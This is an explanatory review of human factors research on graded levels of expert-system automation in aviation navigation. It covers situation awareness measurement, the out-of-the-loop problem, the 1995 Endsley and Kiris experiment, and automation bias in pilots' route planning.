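# Graded expert-system advice in navigation tasks and operator awareness

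## What does it mean for a navigation aid to help at graded levels?

Graded expert-system advice divides a decision between a person and a computer program. The possible divisions, called levels of automation, range from the person working alone to the program deciding and acting while the person watches. At the levels in between, the program recommends an action, asks for consent, or goes ahead unless someone stops it. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have wanted to know how each level affects the operator's understanding of what is happening, because the operator has to carry on alone when the program fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by having people do a navigation task with an expert system that failed.

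### Why cockpit designers wanted expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies stored rules or knowledge to a case and produces a recommendation or a decision. Its builders question specialists and write down what they learn as rules. One rule for a pilot might be to look for an open runway within 200 miles if the destination airport has shut and the fuel will last less than an hour. A separate part of the program matches the rules to the facts of the case to reach a conclusion. In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for the US Air Force, Martin (1986) described the aim as reproducing the reasoning of a specialist such as a master mission planner. Of 179 expert systems in a catalogue that Martin tallied, 52 percent were research prototypes, 30 percent were demonstration prototypes, and only nine systems were commercially available.

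Pilot overload drew the Air Force's interest. Workload had grown with every new sensor and display, and Martin described a pilot who had gone from controlling an airframe to managing a set of complex systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a programme called the Pilot's Associate. Rouse and Hummel (1987), in *The Pilot's Associate*, described it as a network of cooperating expert systems that would help manage information and control the aircraft, with the aim of improving the pilot's awareness of the situation.

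Airline crews faced a more everyday version of the problem when a storm, a closed runway, a sick passenger or a mechanical fault forced them off the planned route and someone had to draw up a new plan in flight. Sexton, Bayles and colleagues (1989) interviewed airline pilots and air traffic controllers for *"Diverter" AI Based Decision Aid Phases I & II*. They found that replanning drew on the aircraft's position, fuel and maintenance state, as well as handbooks, performance data, several kinds of chart, the airline's operations office and the controllers. Pilots often had no time to consult them all and decided on incomplete information. Sexton's team at Lockheed built a prototype for NASA, called Diverter, to gather this information. They found purely rule-based tools too cumbersome for planning on this scale and settled on a planner that followed scripts for the usual sequences of events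 and used rules to handle the abnormal ones.

Palmer's NASA briefing on the project, *Inflight Replanning for Diversions*, listed the factors in choosing a route, including terrain, altitude limits, distance, aircraft condition and weather. In Sexton's design, Diverter presented a plan that the pilot could approve, reject or change, and it rechecked any changed plan for discrepancies, but the pilot made the decision. Palmer's schedule left "human-centered automation issues" to the fifth and last phase of the programme, alongside tests of how the aid handled wrong or missing data, which seems late to find out how an aid affects its user.

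### The five levels

Diverter's designers had picked one way of involving the pilot. Endsley, in a 1987 paper on expert systems for advanced cockpits, laid out five:

1. Manual: the person decides and acts without help.
2. Decision support: the system recommends, and the person decides and acts.
3. Consensual: the system acts if the person agrees.
4. Monitored: the system acts unless the person vetoes.
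5. Full automation: the system decides and acts, and the person has no part in it.

People often call levels 2, 3 and 4 "intermediate", but the operator's role differs at each. With decision support (level 2), the operator carries out the choice. At the consensual level (level 3), the system carries it out if the operator agrees, and at the monitored level (level 4), it does so unless the operator objects. If a distracted pilot doesn't respond to a proposed turn, the aircraft stays on its old course at the consensual level but turns at the monitored level.

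The same level name can also mean different things in different studies. In the ten-level scale used for a later experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), "decision support" means that the person picks the option and the computer carries it out. Anyone comparing results has to check whether the person or the computer carries out the action at each level.

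Intermediate levels of help seemed promising because both ends of the scale had problems. A review of aviation automation from MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a continuum that Wiener described in 1987, with high workload and fatigue at the manual end and boredom, complacency and declining competence at the automatic end.

### One diversion at all five levels

This example and its numbers are invented. An airliner is heading for a coastal airport when a line of storms builds across its track. It has 80 minutes of fuel and three remaining routes, which are the same for the first ten minutes.

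| Route | Normal time | What could go wrong | Chance | Time if it does | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through a gap in the storms | 40 min | The gap closes | 1 in 5 | 90 min | 50 min |
| South, around the storms | 52 min | A queue to land | 1 in 20 | 72 min | 53 min |
| North, around the storms | 47 min | The military closes the airspace | 1 in 10 | 62 min | 48.5 min |

The average weights each time by its chance, so for the direct route it is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 minutes. Suppose the expert system ranks routes by this average and ignores fuel. It puts the north route first and the direct route second. But the direct route has a one-in-five chance of taking 90 minutes, and there is only enough fuel for 80, so any pilot who checks the fuel will rule it out. Omissions like this are realistic. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*,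 an evaluation of a flight-planning aid, starts from the observation that such tools often have incomplete models of the world.

Here is the least that a pilot can get away with at each level.

| Level | Must read | Must compare | Must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Ten figures: three normal times, three chances, three bad-case times, and the fuel | All three routes with each other and with the fuel | Choose a route and enter it in the flight computer |
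| Decision support | The recommendation, "north" | Nothing | Accept it or choose another route, then enter the route |
| Consensual | The proposal, "north" | Nothing | Press "agree" or refuse; the system enters the route |
| Monitored | A notice that the system will select north in 30 seconds | Nothing | Nothing, or press "veto" |
| Full automation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The first step cuts compulsory reading the most, from ten figures to one word, while the later steps mostly remove actions. But these are only minimum requirements. A careful pilot with decision support can still read all ten figures and do the comparison, and loses no knowledge by having the aid. Only an experiment can show whether people keep comparing once they no longer need to.

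Five minutes later, the expert system fails and a controller radios that the military has closed the northern airspace. North will now take 62 minutes for certain, counting from the original decision. South is the right choice because the fuel will last even in its bad case. Direct still looks quicker on average, at 50 minutes against 53, but its bad case would take longer than the fuel will last.

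The manual pilot already knows most of this. She rejected the direct route five minutes ago because of the fuel, and she remembers that the southern route takes 52 minutes, or 72 at worst. She needs one new fact and one comparison. A pilot with decision support who checked the recommendation is in the same position. A pilot who took it on trust knows that the aircraft is going north, since he typed the route in. But he must collect the figures for the other two routes from the weather radar, the charts, the fuel gauge and the controllers, with five minutes left before the routes diverge. If the screen listed a runner-up, he may also remember that it was the direct route, which is dangerous if he doesn't know about the fuel problem.

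At the consensual level the pilot has the same gaps and also has not entered the route himself, so he has less reason to remember where it turns. At the monitored level a pilot who was looking elsewhere during those 30 seconds must first find out which way the aircraft is going. Under full automation the pilot must notice that the system has stopped before he can begin to find out any of this.

### Three levels of situation awareness

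The manual pilot in the example has good situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, repeated to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000 in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, has three levels. A person perceives the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future. Reading that the fuel will last 80 minutes is perception. Seeing that 80 minutes rules out the direct route is comprehension. Projection is expecting the gap to close within a quarter of an hour because the storm cells are drifting together.

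People can have the first level without the second. In the same talk, Endsley described the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew accepted a late change of runway and typed "R" into the flight management computer, because their chart marked the Rozo beacon with that letter. In the computer's database, "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots took over a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course and were still descending when the ground proximity alarm went off. In Endsley's reading, they knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close the terrain was. The automation did not fail, since the computer followed the crew's instruction, and the confusing names on the chart and in the database were partly to blame. Her account is also a reconstruction,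 because nobody could stop the flight and ask the pilots what they knew.

### How SAGAT measures awareness

In a simulator somebody can. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, works like this:

1. The researchers list what an operator in this task needs to know at each of the three levels and turn the list into questions with checkable answers.
2. The operator starts the task. At a random moment the simulation freezes and the displays go blank.
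3. The operator answers from memory. In the invented flight the questions might be how much fuel remains, which routes the aircraft could finish if things went badly, and where the storms will be in ten minutes.
4. The task resumes, and the researchers freeze it again at other random moments.
5. The researchers compare each answer with the true state of the simulation at the freeze. An answer counts as right if it falls within a margin they fixed beforehand, say five minutes of fuel either way. The score is the share of right answers.

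The random timing stops operators from memorising the screen just before a test. The displays are blank so that operators can't read the answers from them. Checking the answers against the simulation avoids relying on operators' own opinion of how well informed they were, which could be high because they don't know what they have missed.

The method is biased because it counts only what the operator remembers. A pilot who doesn't memorize the fuel level because he can glance at the gauge scores as unaware of it, although checking would take him about a second. Guessing also distorts the scores, since a pilot who knows nothing will correctly pick the quickest of three routes one time in three.

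### The out-of-the-loop problem and recovery

A person in a control loop reads the state of a system, decides, acts and sees the effect. People who have been watching automation are less able to take over when it fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley report that they miss changes they should act on, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and let their manual skills decay. Jobs that carry these risks were already common in 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

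Kaber and Endsley's examples include the Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987. Its flaps and slats were in the wrong position, the automatic warning system failed, and the crew had relied on the warning instead of checking for themselves. A milder form of the problem can occur without any failure. Sexton and colleagues noted that if text messages replaced radio calls, pilots would lose some of what they learned about other traffic from the voice channel. Better automation does not obviously help. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) describes a conundrum in which operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

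Recovery is performance after the automation fails or someone withdraws it. Researchers measure it by how long people take to decide, how often they are right, or both. Awareness should help recovery, but skill and luck also affect it. If two pilots both know that south is the right route, the one who has not flown by hand for a year will still fly it less well. A third pilot with no awareness of the situation may guess south at once and record a fast, correct recovery.

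Researchers need to measure both how operators recover from automation failures and what they know about the situation, but it is hard to measure both at once. Kaber and Endsley gave 30 students a simulated control task in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times, handing control to the student for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions. Separating the measurements makes sense because a freeze during a failure would interrupt the recovery, and the questions would hint at what to look for. However, it also means the researchers can't tell what a given student knew when a given failure occurred.

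The two measures can also respond to different things. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness was higher when the computer selected among options, but recovery was worse when the computer carried out the choice. They would have missed the second effect if they had measured only awareness. The 1995 navigation experiment did find low awareness and slow decisions together after the failure, but the definitions of the two measures don't guarantee that result.

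## What did the 1995 navigation experiment test and find?

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, started from the trouble flight crews have taking over when automation fails. They suspected several causes, including lost skills, poor vigilance, and a shift from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. They tested whether people who left a navigation decision to an expert system understood the situation less well, whether they were slower to decide once the system failed, and whether keeping some control reduced these problems. They found some support for all three, though the third result is easy to overstate.

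### How the experiment worked

Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, varied how much control operators kept, and studied how they made decisions after the system failed.

The experiment depends on the expert system failing. While the system works, an operator who accepts every recommendation will do exactly as well as the system, so we can learn little about the operator from good decisions. After it fails, every operator has the same job. If the groups were equally able to begin with, differences in how they cope should come from what they were doing before the failure.

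The people who worked manually were the baseline because they had no help to lose. Without them, a slow decision after the failure would be hard to interpret, because the decision itself might have been difficult.

### Awareness

Endsley and Kiris found lower situation awareness under the automated conditions and thought passive processing was the most likely reason. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment as showing that people lost comprehension, the second level of awareness, while they still had the low-level information that makes up the first. The citation is a single sentence of background and doesn't give the size of the effect.

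A pilot in this state has read the fuel gauge but hasn't realized that he has too little fuel for the direct route, so a bigger gauge wouldn't help. A designer who tested the aid by asking pilots to recall their instrument readings would wrongly conclude that the aid did no harm.

The driving paper reports no finding from the experiment about projection, the third level. Poor comprehension would probably impair projection too, because it is hard to forecast from facts you haven't connected, but that is an inference.

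### Decision time

The experiment's best-known result is that low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. This could be true in two ways.

The conditions with lower awareness also had slower decisions. This is consistent with lower awareness causing the delay, but also with automation harming awareness and decision speed separately. People who have been accepting recommendations might understand less and also be out of practice at choosing. If so, telling them everything about the situation would not make them as fast as the manual group.

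The other pattern is that, among people at the same level of automation, those who knew less decided more slowly. This would be stronger evidence that low awareness caused the delay, because everyone compared would have had the same amount of practice at choosing. Even then, quick thinkers might both learn more and decide faster. In their abstract, Endsley and Kiris claim only that low awareness "corresponded with" the slower decisions, which fits either pattern.

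How much the delay matters depends on the time available. In the invented diversion, the routes don't diverge for another five minutes, so an extra twenty seconds would do no harm, but a crew descending towards a mountain may not have that long.

### Decision accuracy

The abstract reports a decrement in decision time but no result for accuracy, so it doesn't support the claim that automation led people to choose worse routes.

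Slowness and error are different problems, and Kaber and Endsley separate them when describing operators who have been out of the control loop. These operators are often slower to respond, and they may also not know what corrective action to take. In a navigation task, an operator who picks the right route after taking longer to catch up has still recovered. Choosing a route the fuel won't cover is a much worse problem, even if the operator decides faster.

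A longer decision time could even be a good sign, because an operator who realises he has lost track of the situation should check the fuel before choosing. Ideally, one would look at speed, accuracy and confidence together, since the most worrying operator is fast, wrong and sure of himself. The abstract gives no results for confidence or workload either.

### Did intermediate levels match manual control?

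Endsley and Kiris concluded that the operator's level of control was "a major factor in moderating this loss" of awareness. People sometimes take this to mean that intermediate automation solves the problem. But a smaller loss is still a loss. These invented awareness scores show two patterns that would both fit the conclusion:

| Pattern | Manual | Decision support | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
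| Decision support matches manual control | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Decision support only beats full automation | 80% | 70% | 60% |

In the first pattern, a designer could add recommendations to a manual task without reducing awareness. In the second, adding them would cause half the loss that full automation causes. Endsley and Kiris refer to decreased awareness "under automated conditions" in general, which suggests the second pattern but doesn't establish it. The reliable claims are that automation reduced awareness and that the operator's level of control affected how much. The evidence doesn't support saying that any particular intermediate level was as good as manual control.

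Treating the intermediate levels as a group is also a problem. Kaber and Endsley define a passive information processor as someone who observes what another controller does and agrees or disagrees with it. That describes the operator's job at the consensual and monitored levels better than at decision support, where the person still has to act on the choice. So a benefit found with decision support would not show that having the operator only approve the system's choice works equally well.

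### How later authors have used the result

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper, is more cautious about medium automation. It says that the advantage of a medium degree of automation "has been assumed" and that the few systematic studies had somewhat mixed results. It cites Endsley and Kiris for the loss of awareness and manual skills that medium automation is supposed to prevent, which seems the right way to use the experiment. Endsley's later work is among the mixed results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found higher awareness when the computer selected the option, which is hard to reconcile with the view that making the choice keeps people informed.

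Endsley and Kiris listed the loss of manual skills as one possible reason operators have trouble after automation fails, but their reported findings concern awareness and decision time. An operator who is slow to decide may still be able to carry out the decision well.

Later authors also disagree about who counts as out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley include people who monitor automation. The 2022 driving paper follows a 2019 scheme by Merat and colleagues, in which a driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the driving, "on the loop" when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring. Under that scheme, a person attentively watching an expert system is on the loop rather than out of it.

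The driving paper applies the 1995 result to drivers who are on the loop, saying that they are still watching but understand less. If that is right, requiring drivers to keep their eyes on the road won't be enough to preserve their comprehension, even if it improves safety in other ways.

The driving scheme also fits navigation rather poorly, because it ties being in the loop to physical control of the vehicle. Someone who steers by hand but lets a navigation aid choose the route still counts as fully in the loop. Endsley and Kiris automated the navigation task, so their result is much more relevant to what that driver knows about the route than to how well he keeps his lane.

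### Limits of the design

Endsley and Kiris introduce the problem through flight crews, but their abstract doesn't identify the participants as pilots. An experienced pilot knows which facts to look for and might regain awareness of the situation faster than a novice. But the pilot might also have learned to trust the system over years of reliable service, and that kind of trust is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

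The abstract also doesn't give the sample size, the length of practice or the number of failures per person. The number of failures affects how to interpret the delay, because a first failure comes as a surprise, and people who have been through one may start checking the recommendations in case it happens again. If each participant met only one failure, the result would show the effect of surprise but not whether the delay persists. If they met many, it might understate how badly people cope with a rare breakdown, which is the kind that airlines mostly worry about.

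Isolating a navigation decision makes it easier to measure but leaves out most of the work around it. A crew diverting in bad weather also has to fly the aircraft and talk to controllers, which leaves less time to catch up and might make the delay worse. But these jobs also give the crew information that an operator relying on the task display alone would not have. For example, a controller might mention that the northern airspace is about to close.

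## Why might choosing a route keep people better informed than watching?

A pilot has to look at the fuel, the weather and the alternatives to choose a route, but he can also look at them while an expert system chooses, and with more time, so it isn't obvious why watching should leave him knowing less. Endsley and Kiris suggested three causes: lapses of vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and a change in the feedback the operator gets. They listed loss of skill separately, as Endsley did again in slides for her company, SA Technologies.

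### Three possible causes

Vigilance means paying steady attention to something that rarely changes, and complacency is one reason people stop. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes the definition used in American aviation incident reports, which traces complacency to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An operator who has stopped looking will miss basic facts, such as a fuel reading, and will understand less because he can't interpret what he hasn't seen. When the system fails, he will be slow to notice and then slow to collect the figures he needs.

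Parasuraman and colleagues showed this by having people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while watching for engine malfunctions. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, that people caught 70 percent of the malfunctions when they checked the engines themselves, but fewer than 40 percent when they supervised an automated system that checked for them. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) note in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that in the group's first experiment of this kind, the drop disappeared when supervising the automation was the only task. So people could still monitor the automation, but they gave their attention to other tasks. If complacency works this way, it should do the most harm in a busy cockpit and the least when navigation is the operator's only task.

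An operator who processes information passively looks at it but does little with it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, connects this to the generation effect, which is people's better memory for things they have produced themselves. In the invented diversion, a pilot who approves "north" may have read the fuel gauge and the route times without comparing them, so his comprehension should be poor even though his perception is fine. After a failure, he wouldn't have to search for the figures, but he would still need time to think about them.

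Changed feedback means the operator gets different information from before. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) separates intentional changes from unintentional ones. A designer who removes fuel figures from the route page to reduce clutter makes an intentional change. The switch from radio calls to text messages would cause an unintentional one, because pilots would lose traffic information.

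An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew apparently entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud and colleagues blame the design, because the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. When feedback changes, an operator loses perception if a reading is missing and may lose comprehension if the reason for a recommendation is missing. Restoring the information should improve recovery.

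Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was poor feedback, not automation itself. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) summarise his view that automated systems should be made either more or less intelligent, because an intermediate level works only under normal conditions.

### Why passive processing looked most likely

The 1995 participants reportedly kept their low-level information but lost comprehension, which is what passive processing should produce. They should have lost basic facts as well if they had stopped looking or if the display had hidden those facts. Ruling out these two explanations is probably the best argument for Endsley and Kiris's conclusion that passive processing was "most likely responsible", which seems about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

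One weakness of the passive-processing explanation is that feedback includes reasons as well as readings. Wickens gives two explanations for lost comprehension: operators no longer produce the response themselves, and the automation doesn't show what it is doing or why. If an expert system displayed "north" with full fuel and weather readings but no explanation, a pilot could read everything on the screen and still not understand the choice. That pilot's scores would look the same as those of someone who had processed the information passively.

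If pilots are less well informed because they don't choose the route, the remedy is to make them choose, which gives up some of the benefit of automation. If the cause is that they can't see the reasons for the choice, the designer can show the reasons and keep the automation. Wickens calls this second possibility a "free lunch".

The argument also assumes that an inattentive person misses basic facts first. Research on mind wandering gives some reason to doubt this.

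### Mind wandering during automated work

Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that people spend between 24 and 60 percent of their time doing it, depending on the study, and more when a task is easy, long or monotonous.

Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport, following beacons at altitudes given by a controller. At set times, the experimenters asked the pilots what was on their minds. Pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not have to interact with the system. The automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters instead. This is a problem for the idea that an expert system gives pilots time to consider the flight as a whole.

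People whose minds are wandering can also read words without taking in their meaning. Smallwood put different kinds of error into a text, from made-up words to contradictory statements. When readers' minds were wandering, how much their eye movements changed depended on the kind of error, which suggests that inattention comes in degrees. If so, a mildly distracted pilot might read the fuel gauge but miss what it means. This lapse of vigilance would look like passive processing on a SAGAT test.

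Smallwood and colleagues also proposed that someone who takes in less builds a poorer picture of the situation, so the situation holds their attention less well and they take in even less. Gouraud and colleagues find this plausible for operators of automated systems, but they leave open whether complacency lets people's minds wander or mind wandering makes them complacent.

In 2025, researchers from Charles River Analytics, Brown University and Endsley's company looked for signs of passive monitoring in the brain. They used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, while people did simulated cockpit tasks. They could tell active work from monitoring automation with 76 percent accuracy, and one EEG measure of engagement was related to situation awareness. A separate measure, based on blood oxygen in the brain, predicted performance but did not correlate with awareness. Some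 of the EEG difference between doing and monitoring could come from acting more often, and the result doesn't show that monitoring causes people to understand less.

### What controllers learn that monitors don't

Long before the navigation experiment, psychologists had asked whether people who control a system learn something that people who watch it don't. The main test was Kessel and Wickens's *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), which found that controllers detected failures faster and more accurately than monitors, and that experience as a controller helped people who later became monitors.

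Kessel and Wickens describe the experiment in *The Internal Model*, a conference paper. Over six days, eighteen male students either used a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded, so that whoever was steering had to anticipate much more. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout.

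The students who had switched from controlling to monitoring did reliably better than students who began as monitors. Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that monitored throughout gained nothing from its first three days. Monitoring first was little help to students who later controlled the system. They had an advantage on their first day of controlling, but it was gone by the next day and was not statistically reliable overall. Controllers also still did better than monitors who had once been controllers, so both past and current control helped.

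It is uncertain how much of this applies to choosing a route. Kessel and Wickens attributed much of the controllers' advantage to proprioception, the sense of what one's own hand is doing, and choosing between routes provides no such feedback. But Gawron reports that when Kessel and Wickens tested this idea with a joystick that offered no resistance, people detected failures just as well. The students could still feel where their hand was, so this doesn't entirely rule out proprioception. Kessel and Wickens also suggested that a controller can test a hunch by making an input and seeing how the system responds. That could apply to navigation, where a pilot might enter a different route to see how it affects fuel.

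Research with pilots has also produced the opposite result. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with various parts of the steering automated. They took longer to detect a failure when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and those were the only failures they missed completely. To reconcile the two results, Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps if it provides clues about failures and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work. Comparing routes gives a pilot clues about the routes, but whether it leaves him enough attention to use them depends on what else is going on in the cockpit.

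This work also differs from the 1995 experiment in that Kessel and Wickens's students expected failures and only had to notice them. An operator whose expert system has stopped working must also decide what to do.

### Practice as a rival explanation

Each trial was new, so the former controllers must have carried over knowledge of how the system behaved rather than awareness of the current situation. The same might be true of people using decision support, since someone who compares the options before accepting each recommendation gets practice at choosing. When the system fails, that person might decide faster than someone who had been watching full automation, even if both knew equally little about the fuel and the weather.

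Young and Stanton summarise a related point that Bainbridge made in 1983. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including diagnosing faults and taking over, but these skills decay when operators have no chance to practise them.

The best evidence for the practice explanation comes from an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), which Gawron describes. In it, 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some had an interactive aid that made them enter values from the affected subsystems, and others had one that diagnosed the problem automatically. Both aids gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had used the interactive one tackled problems in a more structured way. They seem to have learned a method they could use regardless of what they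 knew about the ship at that moment. But entering the values could also have made them pay more attention to the ship, so practice may not fully explain the difference.

Practice is a much better explanation for differences among beginners than among airline pilots. Wickens describes de-skilling as happening after long use of automation, as when people who rely on calculators forget how to do long division. An experienced navigator wouldn't forget in an afternoon how to compare routes, but a novice might never learn how if the expert system did all the choosing during the experiment.

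People also fail to recover from automation failures when they are unlikely to have forgotten the skill they need, such as braking. Young and Stanton report a driving-simulator experiment in which adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, failed to respond when that car braked. A third of the participants hit the car.

### Does awareness cause faster recovery?

Even if practice isn't the answer, automation could still be harming awareness and decision speed separately, and many experiments can't rule this out. For example, in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) found that more automation led to both poorer awareness and poorer performance during faults, which we would expect whether or not the loss of awareness caused the poorer performance. Wickens thinks lost awareness causes poor recovery,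 but also warns that the correlation doesn't establish this.

Wickens reports an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues that comes closer to a causal test. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a run of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side. This group scored higher on SAGAT than the others, and the first failure hurt their performance much less.

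Both halves used the same aid, so a difference in the level of automation can't explain the result. The extra display may have helped the controllers know where the other aircraft was before the bad advice appeared, or they may have looked at the display only when the advice appeared. Only the first explanation would show that awareness before a failure improves recovery.

A better test would vary awareness and practice separately and keep the level of automation the same. Suppose everyone uses full automation. Beforehand, half of the participants practise choosing routes for other flights, while the rest spend the same time on an unrelated task. Just before the system fails, half of each group hear a briefing on the current flight that covers the fuel and the risks of each route but doesn't name the best one. The others hear an equally long briefing about something irrelevant, so that nobody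 gains an advantage merely from being roused. These invented decision times show what each explanation would lead us to expect:

| Group | If only awareness matters | If only practice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither practice nor briefing | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Briefing only | 25 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Practice only | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Both | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |

If all four groups took 40 seconds, neither explanation would work, and the shock of suddenly having to take over would be a more promising explanation. The researchers would also need to record which routes people chose and, like Kaber and Endsley, separate the SAGAT questions from the failures.

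This test would not separate passive processing from changed feedback. To do that, researchers could have one person choose routes by hand and explain each choice aloud while another watched the same screens and listened. If the watcher still understood less, missing information could not be the reason. An eye tracker would help show whether the watcher had stopped looking, but people can look at a fuel gauge while thinking about something else, so the researchers would also have to ask whether the watcher's attention had wandered.

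## Do flight planners notice when a recommended route is poor?

An expert system can keep running and still give poor advice. Suppose the system in the invented diversion ranked routes by their normal flight time. It would recommend the direct route, which could take longer to fly than the fuel would last, and the screen would look the same as when the advice is good.

Losing advice and getting bad advice test different abilities. When a system stops, operators have to choose for themselves, and researchers can time how long they take, as Endsley and Kiris did. Bad advice doesn't prompt operators to choose for themselves, and they may accept it within seconds, so researchers need to count how many take the bad route.

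Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or miss something because the machine didn't report it. Experiments with airline pilots have found signs of both in route planning, but most of the groups were too small to show how strong the effect is.

### Thirty pilots and a bad recommendation

Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy ran the experiment in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* (1994). They tested 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot used a planning aid that showed a map, the current weather, a one-hour forecast, and the time and fuel each route would need. The pilots all worked through four cases in the same order. In each case, storms threatened the planned route and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do.

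Ten pilots used each version of the aid:

- Sketching only: the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- Routes on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them.
- Route shown unasked: the program also displayed a route of its own at the start, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

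The pilot made the decision in every version. Both versions in which the program proposed routes count as decision support on Endsley's five-level scale, so any difference between them comes from something the scale does not cover.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. Some of the storms reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When set to avoid all turbulence and rain, the program proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms. Layton and colleagues considered this a poor choice because summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two might grow together. The program did not account for that risk because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, but it crossed some forecast turbulence, so the program offered it only to pilots who relaxed the limits.

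| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Routes on request | Route shown unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out routes on more than one side of the storms | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Most pilots avoided the poor route in every version, including six of the ten who were shown it without asking. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton's team reported no significance test for this comparison. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time.

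The evidence that the program's suggestions influenced pilots' choices is much stronger. In the first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 who could get routes from the program took its path, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own routes chose that path, and six stayed further away. Differences this large would occur by chance less than four times in a thousand. Both paths were reasonable, so following the program did no harm on that flight.

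The team also ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and described it in a report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion shown early can affect how people assess a situation and judge the alternatives. The 30 pilots in that paper are probably the same ones, so the dispatchers are the only new evidence.

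### How an early suggestion changes the decision

It would be natural to assume that the four pilots who took the poor route after seeing it unasked had simply trusted the computer. But nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, which is more than in either of the other groups. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and Layton's team used the recordings to trace how several of them looked at a better route and still ended up with the bad one:

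1. The program displayed the eastern route at the start.
2. The pilot drew a western route or got the program to produce one.
3. He checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it.
4. He had no other alternative in mind, so he went back to the eastern route without considering whether the storms on either side of it might grow.

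The program had picked the eastern route because its forecast showed no turbulence there, so checking turbulence was bound to favour that route. Checking how close each route came to a severe storm would have favoured the western one. Turbulence also wasn't a good reason to reject the western route. A pilot in the group that could request routes found the same problem, raised the altitude of that part of the flight, and kept the route.

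Pilots with a route already on the screen could also fall back on it, whereas a sketcher who rejected his own western route had to draw another. Two sketchers made six attempts each before settling on a route.

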